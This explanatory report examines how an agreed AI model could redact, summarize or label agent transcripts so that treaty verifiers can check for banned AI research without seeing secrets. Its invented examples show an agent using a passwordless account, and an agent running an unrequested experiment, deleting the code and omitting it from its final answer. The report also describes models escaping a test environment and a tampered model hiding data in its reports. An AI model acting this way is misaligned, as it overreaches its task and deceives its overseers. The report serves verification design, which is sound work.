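# AI Redaction and Summarization of Agent Transcripts for Treaty Verifiers

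## Agent transcripts and why hosts will not hand them over

AI redaction and summarization of agent transcripts is a proposed way of checking compliance with an international agreement that limits AI research. Governments would want to know what the AI systems in each other's data centers had been working on. Those systems leave detailed transcripts, but the transcripts are full of trade and military secrets that no government would willingly show a rival. Instead, an AI model acceptable to both sides would read the transcripts on the premises and release only a censored copy, a summary or a verdict. No treaty uses such a system, and the agreement it would check does not exist yet.

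### Agents and their transcripts

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A person gives it an instruction. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to open a file, run a program, or start a job on a computing cluster. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which writes more reasoning and another command. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

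The transcript is the full record of that loop. Here is an invented one, much shortened, from a company that runs an older model for paying customers.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The support model has been slow since Tuesday. Fix it, then use the spare chips to repeat test 212. |
| Reasoning | The slowdown began when the job scheduler changed. Check the log. |
| Tool call | Open Tuesday's serving log. |
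| Result | 4,000 lines, among them patients' messages to a hospital help desk and a queue labelled "navy sonar, priority 1". |
| Reasoning | The old maintenance account still opens the scheduler without a password. Use it to restore Monday's settings. |
| Tool call | Restore settings. Train a small model on 8 chips with the new attention layer. |
| Result | Settings restored. Error 3% lower than with the standard layer, for the same computing. |
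| Final answer | Speed is back to normal. Test 212 repeated, results in the usual folder. |

The repair is routine maintenance, but the test is an experiment on the attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. A research agreement would probably ban this experiment, because a better attention layer makes models cheaper to train. The evidence of what was tested is in the middle of the transcript. Someone who saw only the instruction and the final answer would learn that the agent had repeated "test 212", but not what that test was.

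### What an agreement would restrict

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have published a full draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing anyone may use to train a model, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, and ban some kinds of research. The draft includes the research ban because better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year.

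Article VIII of the draft covers research that advances general AI capabilities and research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on more efficient AI chips. It allows specialized applications such as drug discovery and climate modeling. The draft divides the covered research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), uses "restricted research" only for the prohibited work, which is a narrower and more convenient meaning.

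Any check on restricted research involves a host and a verifier. The host is the state or company whose data center ran the agents and holds the transcripts. The verifier is the foreign state or international body that must judge whether the host kept to the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each be both host and verifier, since they would inspect each other.

Under Article IX of the draft, each state would create an agency to stay in contact with researchers close to the banned areas and punish those who violate the ban. An international division would add its own checks, such as interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment, and having the two leading powers post auditors inside high-risk organizations. The division would then write reports for the coalition's governing council, "keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible".

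All of these examples concern people, which fits the draft's plan to halt AI progress before AI systems could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that once such systems exist, an agreement has to control running models as well as training them, which requires more invasive measures than their framework contains. An inspector can ask a researcher about last year's work, but an agent normally has no memory of a finished run beyond what someone saved, so the inspector has to rely on the transcript instead of an interview.

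No such treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist. Interest has grown since. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which still falls far short of negotiating a ban.

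### How much of the research agents do

Transcripts are worth a diplomatic dispute only if agents do much of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

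OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. This caveat matters less to a verifier than to a forecaster, because a verifier needs to know how much research passes through agents and leaves a record, whatever the reason. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cites the same OpenAI report, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At that rate, a laboratory of 1,000 researchers would generate about 46,000 hours of agent activity daily, far more than a team of human inspectors could follow. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision,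 and the estimate rests partly on Claude's own ratings.

People still choose the direction of research. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), sorted the output of the company's agents by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on normaltech.ai, goes further and describes leading agents' performance on open-ended research as poor.

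So transcripts are better evidence of which experiments a host ran than of who thought of them. An idea that two researchers worked out at a whiteboard would appear in a transcript only when one of them told an agent to test it. A record of that test is still useful to a verifier, because many ideas in machine learning are worth little until someone tests them. Agents are also contributing more of the ideas. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they sampled from the work behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, but told the company that Codex, its coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

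Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and includes checks on prompts, tool use and outputs in a catalogue of 28 possible verification mechanisms. Checking content could also help verifiers catch small experiments. Scher cites an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) for around half of the innovations in those models. An experiment that small is easy to lose among the ordinary jobs of a large data center, and a verifier who measured only chip use or electricity could well miss it. Close monitoring of AI systems also meets fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. However, it does not address the problem of data centers unknown to the verifier, which Scher considers the hardest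 in the field.

### What a rival could learn

A transcript detailed enough to show what a host studied will also reveal secrets. These fall roughly into four kinds: training methods, security weaknesses, customer data and military work.

AI companies would feel the loss of their training methods first. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. A rival who read the invented transcript would learn from two lines that a new attention layer works and how much it helps, and would get the rest from the code behind the tool call. The gain from such a secret can be very large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the usual rate. Many ideas that do well in small experiments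 disappoint at larger scale, so a list of failed ideas would also save a rival the expense of testing them.

A leak of this kind would hurt the agreement as well as the host, because it would spread the knowledge that the ban is meant to contain. Article VIII forbids states from sharing prohibited research. Read literally, it could forbid a host from handing over the transcript of a violation.

Transcripts reveal security weaknesses because agents maintain the computer systems they run on, and they write down which account opens which machine, what is out of date and what went wrong when they tried something. A rival who read about the maintenance account without a password, for example, could use it to get inside and copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or damage the host's work. IFP recounts that in July 2026 several instances of unreleased OpenAI models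 broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A complete transcript of those runs would give a reader tested directions for breaking into OpenAI, at least until the company had repaired every flaw.

Transcripts would often contain customer data, because an agreement of the MIRI type lets companies keep serving existing models. Much of a monitored data center's work would then involve other people's private information, such as a manufacturer's unreleased designs, a bank's source code, or a patient's letter to a hospital. A foreign competitor could profit from the designs. An intelligence service might be more interested in the letter, if the patient were an official with debts or an illness to hide. These customers and patients never agreed to an inspection, and the host may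 owe them confidentiality by contract or by law.

The host government has the most to lose when transcripts cover military work. From the text of a sonar project, a rival could learn what the equipment can detect and, perhaps more usefully, what its designers have failed to make it detect. Even from the label on the queue, a foreign reader can learn that the navy relies on this data center and that the building is therefore worth attacking.

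Article X of the MIRI draft obliges the treaty body to take precautions with "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets", and Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence-sharing arrangements that nobody passes information on without the consent of the state that supplied it. But these rules govern what a verifier does with material after reading it. When the auditor is American and the host is Chinese, or the other way round, a secret reaches the rival state as soon as the auditor reads it. Scher and colleagues also list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the costs of their proposal.

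AI companies already withhold this sort of material from much friendlier readers than treaty verifiers. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent research organization that evaluates AI systems, deep access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Rundown AI reported that Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discussed the public version and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version, although the investigators were Cotra's colleagues at METR. A redacted record can therefore support a judgement, at least for a reader who trusts the people who saw the original, but a foreign verifier would have little of that trust.

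The lines a verifier most needs are often the ones a host most wants to hide. The new attention layer and its effect on training mark test 212 as restricted research, and they are also what a rival would copy. A host that has done nothing wrong has the same problem, because it would have to show its methods to prove that a training run used only old ones. Honest and cheating hosts both have good reason to withhold raw transcripts, so a verifier can conclude very little from a refusal.

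## Proposals for an agreed AI that reads everything and reports only findings

A host might tolerate a reader that forgot everything afterwards and could report only what both sides had agreed to release. An AI model might meet those conditions, though no human inspector does. Since 2025, several groups have proposed checks of this kind, usually as part of larger schemes for verifying limits on AI. For agent transcripts, the reader would be an agreed model, meaning an AI model with fixed weights and instructions that both sides accept. Researchers have built and tested some of the parts such a system would need.

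### The pipeline case

An invented example illustrates what the agreed model would have to find. Suppose a company may retrain its customer-support model every week on new customer documents, as long as it uses the same training method as before the agreement. Software called a data pipeline cleans the documents and feeds them to the model. This takes nine hours, and an employee tells an agent to cut that to under four.

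The agent's transcript has 600 entries. For the first 280, the agent times each stage of the pipeline and rewrites a slow filter. Then it reasons that the pipeline would have less to process if the model could learn as much from fewer documents. It works out a new training method, trains two small models on 16 chips for three hours to compare the method with the usual one, and finds that the new method reaches the same accuracy with 30% less computing. By entry 320 it has deleted the test code and gone back to the filter. Its final answer gives the pipeline's new running time, three and a half hours, and doesn't mention the test.

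Under an agreement that bans work on new training methods, those 40 entries record restricted research, although nobody ordered it and the employee may never learn of it. The other 560 entries record permitted maintenance and are full of customers' documents. The verifier needs to know that the agent tested a new training method, while the host wants to keep the method itself secret. A finding such as "the agent compared a new training method with the standard one, on 16 chips for three hours" could in principle satisfy both.

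### From transcript to finding

The basic design has seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capture | Logging software records each agent's run as it happens. | The host runs the machines; the verifier inspects the logging software. |
| 2. Transfer | The transcript goes to the agreed model in a sealed environment. | The host sends it; both sides guard the environment. |
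| 3. Reading | The agreed model applies instructions that both sides approved. | Neither side can change the model or the instructions alone. |
| 4. Limited output | Software blocks anything outside an agreed format. | Both sides fix the format in advance. |
| 5. Leak check | The host looks for secrets in the output before it leaves. | The host, within limits set by the agreement. |
| 6. Release | The verifier receives the output, and the environment erases the transcript. | Both sides watch. |
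| 7. Follow-up | The verifier asks about anything the model flagged. | The verifier starts it; the agreement obliges the host to answer. |

The host has most control at the start, because the transcripts come from its own machines. If it omitted the pipeline run from the log, none of the later steps would matter. So the verifier would have to inspect the logging software and confirm that no chips ran without it.

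The leak check poses a different problem. The host needs to be able to block reports in case the model reveals a customer's designs, but if it could do so secretly, it could also hide a report that mentioned a new training method. A workable compromise might let the host withhold a report but not alter it, and let the verifier see that a report was missing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be unfair to a host that refused to hand over raw transcripts, but much fairer to one that withheld a single sentence with no technical detail.

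### A model as go-between

People who don't trust each other have traditionally computed things from their secrets by giving the secrets to an intermediary they all trust or by using cryptography. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using an AI model as the intermediary. Their opening example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a model, a prompt asking which of two numbers is bigger, and rules that the inputs must be whole numbers of a fixed size and that the model may answer only "first" or "second".

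In general terms, one party holds private data x₁, the other holds private data x₂, and they want to compute an agreed function, y = F(x₁, x₂). The answer should be correct, and neither party should learn the other's data. Under a treaty, x₁ would be the host's transcripts, and x₂ would be the verifier's test questions if the verifier kept those secret. F would determine whether the transcripts contain restricted research.

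Cryptographers can compute F securely if they can write it as a circuit of simple logical or arithmetic steps. This is easy for comparing two numbers, but nobody knows how to write "is this restricted research?" as a compact circuit. They could instead run a whole language model under encryption, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) puts the time this takes with existing cryptographic methods at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token report would take about 28 hours to write, not counting the time to read the transcript.

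Shumailov and colleagues would instead let the model read the unencrypted text, inside an environment that meets three conditions. The model must be stateless, retaining nothing between jobs. Information must enter and leave only by fixed routes that both parties can check. And the model must be good enough at the task, and free enough of hidden aims, for both parties to accept its answers. In their hypothetical version, the model is built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, cut the power to wipe its memory, and let it output only a number from 1 to 10.

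Such a system would offer weaker guarantees than cryptography. A cryptographic proof depends on the hardness of a mathematical problem, whereas Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic and that nobody could fully prove them, because human language is too imprecise. They wrote in January 2025 that engineers could meet all three conditions only in part. They also note that making the model's weights public would let both parties check which model is running, but would let anyone search privately for inputs that fool it.

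Duddu and He then built a working prototype. They ran language models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner and can sign a statement of which program it is running. They found that this alone doesn't protect secrets, because the model can repeat them in its output. So they trained the model to resist prompts designed to make it quote sensitive text, and added a monitor that checks each answer and rewords any that still reveals a secret. In one of their tasks, a party asks questions about another party's document and should get correct answers without learning the details the owner has marked as sensitive. Across three kinds of task, they report negligible leakage, answers nearly as good as the unmodified model's, and a loss of less than six percentage points on unrelated work.

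These results make the leak check in the basic design look feasible, at least for text much simpler than an agent's transcript. But two of the prototype's assumptions would cause trouble in a treaty. First, Duddu and He let the data's owner decide what counts as sensitive. In the pipeline case, the host would surely mark everything about its new training method as sensitive, and the monitor might then reword the finding until it was useless. Both sides would have to agree on what the host could protect, and that couldn't include the fact that a test took place. Second, the prototype requires every party to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of verification based on chip features, especially between the United States and China.

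### What the model would read

The proposals differ in which records the AI would examine. Scher's catalogue of verification mechanisms includes AI review of all production and research code at high-risk organizations, the ones most able to do restricted research. Scher suggests extending it to experiment logs and research documents. Inspectors might receive a finding such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research", but none of the code. Programmers already use AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot to look for bugs and security flaws, and developers could adapt some of these to look for violations.

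In the pipeline case, a code review might find nothing because the agent deleted the test code, but the transcript would still show what happened. In a separate proposal in the same catalogue, Scher suggests running classifiers (models that sort inputs into fixed categories) on everything people and agents do with AI models on monitored chips, which would cover the transcript. Many AI companies already do this to catch prohibited uses such as weapons work, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. The catalogue also includes a review of the code for training runs on monitored clusters to check for new methods, which would catch the company if it adopted the agent's method for its weekly retraining.

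Scher ranks code review and the monitoring of AI use among the best methods for organizations the verifier knows about, but sees serious difficulties with both. An outside inspector has to be sure that the right review happens whenever it should. The reviewing AI has to be competent, resistant to jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions) and not trying to sabotage the verification. Users or agents might disguise restricted work. And because running a model takes relatively few chips, the monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Scher considers proving this coverage to outsiders a much larger problem than building the monitoring classifier.

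*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes in more detail what to record. Each AI company would keep a database of all the computing it uses. An entry for a research job would include the owner, chips, time, code and datasets, plus a pointer to the agent that started the job. An entry for the company's own use of its models would include the transcript and pointers to any research jobs that the agent launched.

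Those pointers would be very useful to an agreed model. The database would have an entry for the three-hour comparison on 16 chips, including the deleted code and a link to the pipeline agent. A reader who missed the test among 600 transcript entries could still find it by starting from the database entry and asking why a maintenance agent had started a training job.

The database would lack transcripts from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep their text. Dean and Larsen would still log the chips, times and token counts. Such an agreement protects a hospital's letters, but it would also make a customer account an obvious place to hide restricted research. A treaty might have to let the agreed model read this text at the time of use, before the company discards it.

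### Where the reading would happen

A host would prefer to keep its transcripts in its own building, and a verifier would prefer not to rely on a computer that the host can open unobserved. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that each side guards against the other. The verifier supplies and operates the computers so that the host can't rig them. The host controls the room around them. Its guards block radio signals and wires, watch what appears on the screens, and check that no operator leaves with a storage device. The cluster can take in large amounts of data but send out only a little. The host would also check the content of that output. If it knows some of the tests, it can predict part of the output and examine anything unexpected more closely.

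*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes testing the host's data in a neutral data center. The host does its ordinary work in a separate data center whose hardware both sides have inspected. As it works, equipment there produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that commit the host to specific data without revealing it. The verifier receives only the strings. Later, the host sends the data in encrypted form to the neutral center, which the two sides have built, inspected and secured together, probably in a neutral country. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier strings, so the host can't substitute an altered copy. They then run the verifier's tests, which the host can't see. Both sides learn the results, and the center deletes the data.

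Harack and colleagues have in mind complete records of computing operations, which would include an agent's transcript, and they mention that the tests could include a specialized AI system that reads text. The main advantage of a neutral center is that neither side owns the building. If the parties disputed a result, centers in other countries could repeat the test. The drawback is that a record of the host's secrets leaves its territory, even if only in encrypted form. States may find this unacceptable for military work, and the same report leaves open whether they would ever accept detailed commitments of this kind about military hardware.

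The scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues can't by itself verify computing that uses outside tools such as the internet, because a model could send data out and bring results back in. They think this problem may have no solution. In the pipeline case, the agent might have rented 16 chips from a foreign cloud company and run the comparison there. The transcript would show the request and the result if the agent recorded them honestly, but nobody could check what the rented chips had done. Agents use outside tools all the time, so a verifier would have to restrict those connections or accept weaker evidence about them.

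None of this infrastructure was ready in 2025, when Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-center computing could not yet be verified. They thought verification would be possible after about five years of serious effort. A small part of the idea has been tried in a pilot program. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used existing chip security features to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined. The participants were cooperating, however, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack the current versions of those features.

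### What comes out, and what happens next

In the strictest arrangement, the verifier would receive only a single "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues give a good reason for this limit. A verifier may want to keep its test questions secret so that the host can't prepare for them, but then the host can't tell whether the questions are about compliance or trade secrets. With only a pass or fail result, the verifier can't extract much even if they are about trade secrets.

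Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of test that could produce the answer. Programmers could write a fixed test in advance, which is easy for both sides to inspect but requires them to foresee every way of breaking the rules. Human auditors could adapt their questions to what they find, but they would leave knowing secrets unless the host isolated them. AI auditors could adapt too, and the two sides could wipe the AI's memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, when it was unclear how soon AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. OpenAI's figures on research tasks suggest that capability has become less of an obstacle since then, although they don't measure reliability when a host is trying to deceive the AI auditor.

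If the AI reported only "fail" in the pipeline case, the verifier would learn that the run contained restricted research, but not whether an agent had strayed from its task for three hours or the company had a secret program to develop better training methods. The AI could report more than one word without releasing the full transcript. Baker and colleagues suggest, for example, that auditors might also learn which parts of a host's declaration deserve a closer look.

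Somebody has to deal with the flags, whatever their format. Scher wants automated systems to pass a case to human reviewers only when necessary. Baker and colleagues offer increasingly burdensome responses to an ambiguous finding. The verifier could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks on one part of the host's operations or a temporary pause at a cluster, or impose partial penalties. In the pipeline case, a request for clarification might be enough. The host could show the employee's instruction, which asked only for a faster pipeline, and let the agreed model search later transcripts for further use of the method. If the method appeared in another team's training run, the verifier would have reason to investigate.

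Baker and colleagues describe tests for large projects, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They say their methods would not necessarily work for smaller projects, though detailed monitoring of chips or the network traffic between them might help. The agent's experiment used 16 chips for an afternoon. A treaty that banned such an experiment would need more detailed records than most of the mechanisms Baker and colleagues propose would supply.

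### Audited reports of computing use

AI companies could try a related scheme before any treaty exists. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls on them to report regularly how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and to let outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would confirm that the computing they can see matches the company's account and that the company has no other computing.

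Dean and Larsen describe a scheme in which a company logs its work, then uses both AI and people to classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as harmless. Transcripts would feed the classification, but the public would see only percentages and descriptions. The important difference from a treaty filter is that the company runs the classification itself and an auditor checks it later. A foreign government would probably want the AI that reads the transcripts to be outside the company's control.

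Anthropic has voluntarily taken some steps in this direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes sharing three measurements with the public, including how the company divides its computing. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. These evaluators would be more like resident inspectors than an AI filter, and the arrangement depends on a degree of trust that rival states don't have.

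Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method of logging and classifying would not hold up in a real slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. The figure is an argued estimate for a system nobody has built, and it assumes the extra measures are in place and work. It also depends on sorting the jobs correctly, and Dean and Larsen admit that "capabilities" work is hard to define precisely. They warn that a company could misclassify it without openly lying. In the blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

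A 6% error could be tolerable for a limit on computing. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing. If the 6% means six percentage points of the total, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. That is two-fifths more than the cap allows but far below the 64% in their illustration of a company that isn't slowing down.

Missing a small job matters much more under a ban on particular research. A company with a million chips has 336 million chip-hours every two weeks, and the pipeline agent's experiment used 48 of them, or one part in seven million. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would treat activities that need little computing as negligible. They would also rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research through. Ignoring small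 jobs makes sense for slowing AI progress as a whole, but the 48 chip-hours in the pipeline case produced a method that cuts the computing needed for training by 30%, and the company could use it in every later training run.

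## What redacted text, summaries and compliance labels each reveal

The agreed model could report the pipeline agent's experiment as redacted text, a summary or a compliance label. Redaction removes or masks passages of the transcript and leaves the rest unchanged. In a summary, the agreed model describes one or more transcripts in new text. A compliance label is one value from a short fixed list, such as "permitted", "controlled" (allowed under monitoring), "restricted", "needs review" and "incomplete record".

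| Format | Report on the pipeline case |
|---|---|
| Redacted text (extract) | The pipeline would have less to process if the model could learn as much from fewer documents. ████████████████ before each training step. Train two small models on 16 chips, one with ██████████ and one with the usual method. Result: same accuracy, ██% less computing. Delete the test code. |
| Summary | An agent told to speed up a data pipeline also compared a new training method with the usual one. It trained two small models on 16 chips for three hours, then deleted the test code. Its final answer did not mention the test. The rest of the run was maintenance. |
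| Compliance label | Restricted |

Redacted text gives the verifier the most information. The surviving words come from the transcript itself, so an inspector can follow the order of events, check the 16 chips against the data center's computing records, and form an independent view of whether the test was restricted research. The host risks exposing anything the agreed model failed to mask and anything a reader can infer from the rest. The verifier loses the technical details, which may decide the case. Because the method is masked, an inspector can't tell whether it was really new or one the company had used before the agreement.

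With a summary, the verifier can check the stated facts against other records, but can't check whether important facts were left out. If the agreed model had written only that the agent "looked for ways to reduce the pipeline's workload", the sentence would have been true but would have hidden the violation. A summary is less risky for the host than redacted text because it doesn't have to include any customer documents or code. But the model writes it in its own words, and a careless phrase could reveal the method.

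Compliance labels let the verifier count runs and compare sites, so an inspector could ask why one data center has far more restricted runs than another. The host reveals little beyond the violation itself, but the verifier gets no explanation, just as with a bare "fail".

### How much each format can carry

The size of an output, measured in bits, limits how much it can leak. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *n* values carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, so a label from a list of five carries at most about 2.3 bits.

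Free text carries far more information. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can predict much of it from what came before. A 150-word summary has about 900 characters including spaces, so it carries roughly 900 bits. If the 600 entries of the pipeline transcript average 100 words each and redaction leaves half of them, the verifier receives 30,000 words, or about 180,000 bits.

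Most of those bits would normally describe routine work. The upper limit matters because someone might have tampered with the agreed model so that it hides data in its reports. For example, it could write "began" for a one and "started" for a zero, and a reader would see only an ordinary sentence. A password of 24 random lower-case letters and digits contains 124 bits. A tampered model could in principle fit it easily into a single 150-word summary, but would need at least 54 five-value labels to send it. The weights of a large model would be much harder to leak this way, because a trillion eight-bit weights would fill about nine billion summaries.

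A fixed list also makes the limit easy to enforce, because simple software can block everything except the five permitted words without interpreting the transcript or recognizing secrets. The host still has to track total leakage, which can build up over many answers.

Bits measure the quantity of information, not its value. The queue label "navy sonar" is ten characters long, but a foreign navy might prefer it to 10,000 words about a slow filter. A compliance label can harm the host in the same way if its possible values include one such as "military work".

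### Guessing what is behind the mask

Redaction can fail even when the agreed model masks every secret word. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024), a former chair of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, warns that language models are well suited to guessing the missing words in redacted government documents. The surrounding text gives context, and the size of a black box shows the length of the text it hides, sometimes to the exact character.

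The redacted extract above has all of these clues. The first sentence shows that the new method is about learning more from each document. The words after the first box show when the method acts. The box before the percent sign has room for two digits, so the saving is between 10% and 99%. A rival's researchers could ask a language model for a hundred methods that fit these clues.

An AI company could then test its guesses by experiment, whereas a foreign intelligence service often has no way to confirm a guess about a redacted document. The extract gives the scale of the test, 16 chips, so a rival with thousands of chips could test a hundred candidates in a few days. Knowing that some method of this kind works also helps researchers a lot, because they would otherwise have to wonder whether to look for one.

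Separate releases make redacted text easier to guess. Klein is especially concerned that an adversary might compare a redacted document with a fuller version obtained from a later release or by theft. Agent transcripts would allow many such comparisons, because agents on the same project open the same files and repeat each other's results. If the agreed model masked a method's name in 99 transcripts but missed it in the hundredth, a reader could fill in the other 99.

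A verifier with its own copy of the agreed model could also try to reverse the redaction. It could write thousands of invented transcripts, run the model on them, and train a second model on the pairs of original and redacted text. An expert Klein consulted called real pairs of this kind "gold" for an adversary, and the verifier could make its own pairs without stealing anything.

Klein's essay makes its argument without an experiment. It gives no figure for how often a model guesses correctly, and Klein allows that most guesses might be wrong. But a host also has to consider future readers, because it can't take back text that a stronger model might decode next year.

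Canadian oversight bodies replace a sensitive passage with a general description in square brackets, so the length of the original is no longer a clue. In the pipeline case, the second box would become "[a new training method]", which tells the verifier more than a black box does. But the reader has to trust whoever wrote the description. Klein recommends that the body that wrote the document also write the bracketed text, and that the classification reviewers only confirm that it is safe to release. In a treaty, the agreed model could write the descriptions, which would go through the same leak check as any other output.

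### Results from AI-assisted declassification

The US State Department already uses AI to decide which old classified records it can release. US rules require agencies to declassify records of permanent historical value after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason not to. The State Department's *State AI Pilot Results June 24 2024* (2024) says that review by humans alone is unsustainable because the number of diplomatic cables keeps growing. Department staff trained a model on reviewers' past decisions about cables from the mid-1990s.

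The model works more like a labeller than a redactor. According to Government Executive (2023), it labels whole cables for declassification or withholding when its confidence is high, and marks the rest for manual review. People also check a random sample of the high-confidence cables from both groups. The American Historical Association stresses that the software only sorts cables and doesn't understand their contents.

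Government Executive reported that in a pilot on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time and cut the manual work by up to 63%. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records* quotes an official who put the agreement at 97% to 99%. For the 1998 cables, State Department slides hosted by the National Academies show that staff retrained the model after a first round of checks and then had to review only 20% of the cables themselves. They also checked 2,037 of the cables the model had declassified and agreed with 99.5% of those decisions.

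These are good results, but most of the cables were easy. The department declassified 98% of the 1998 batch, so a model that approved every cable would also have scored well. The cables it withheld, about 2%, all came from the group that people had reviewed. The pilot therefore supports having software clear the routine cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. That would suit a data center where most transcripts record ordinary maintenance.

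The pilot provides much less evidence about protecting secrets from a rival. The cables were 25 years old and had a uniform structure, whereas an agent's transcript may describe a method invented that morning. The department also measured the model's agreement with its own reviewers, who may miss the same things the model does. Showing what the released cables give away would require a test in which a skilled adversary tries to reconstruct the withheld material. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US military has also started an AI pilot, for classifying and handling military information.

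### Clio and summaries of private conversations

AI companies have more direct experience with summaries. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that lets its staff study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out private details.
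2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A second model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. A third model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 conversations, using an AI auditor that scored privacy from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, falling to 1.5% after the first summaries. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The auditor had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. Anthropic also used Clio for enforcement, finding a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed.

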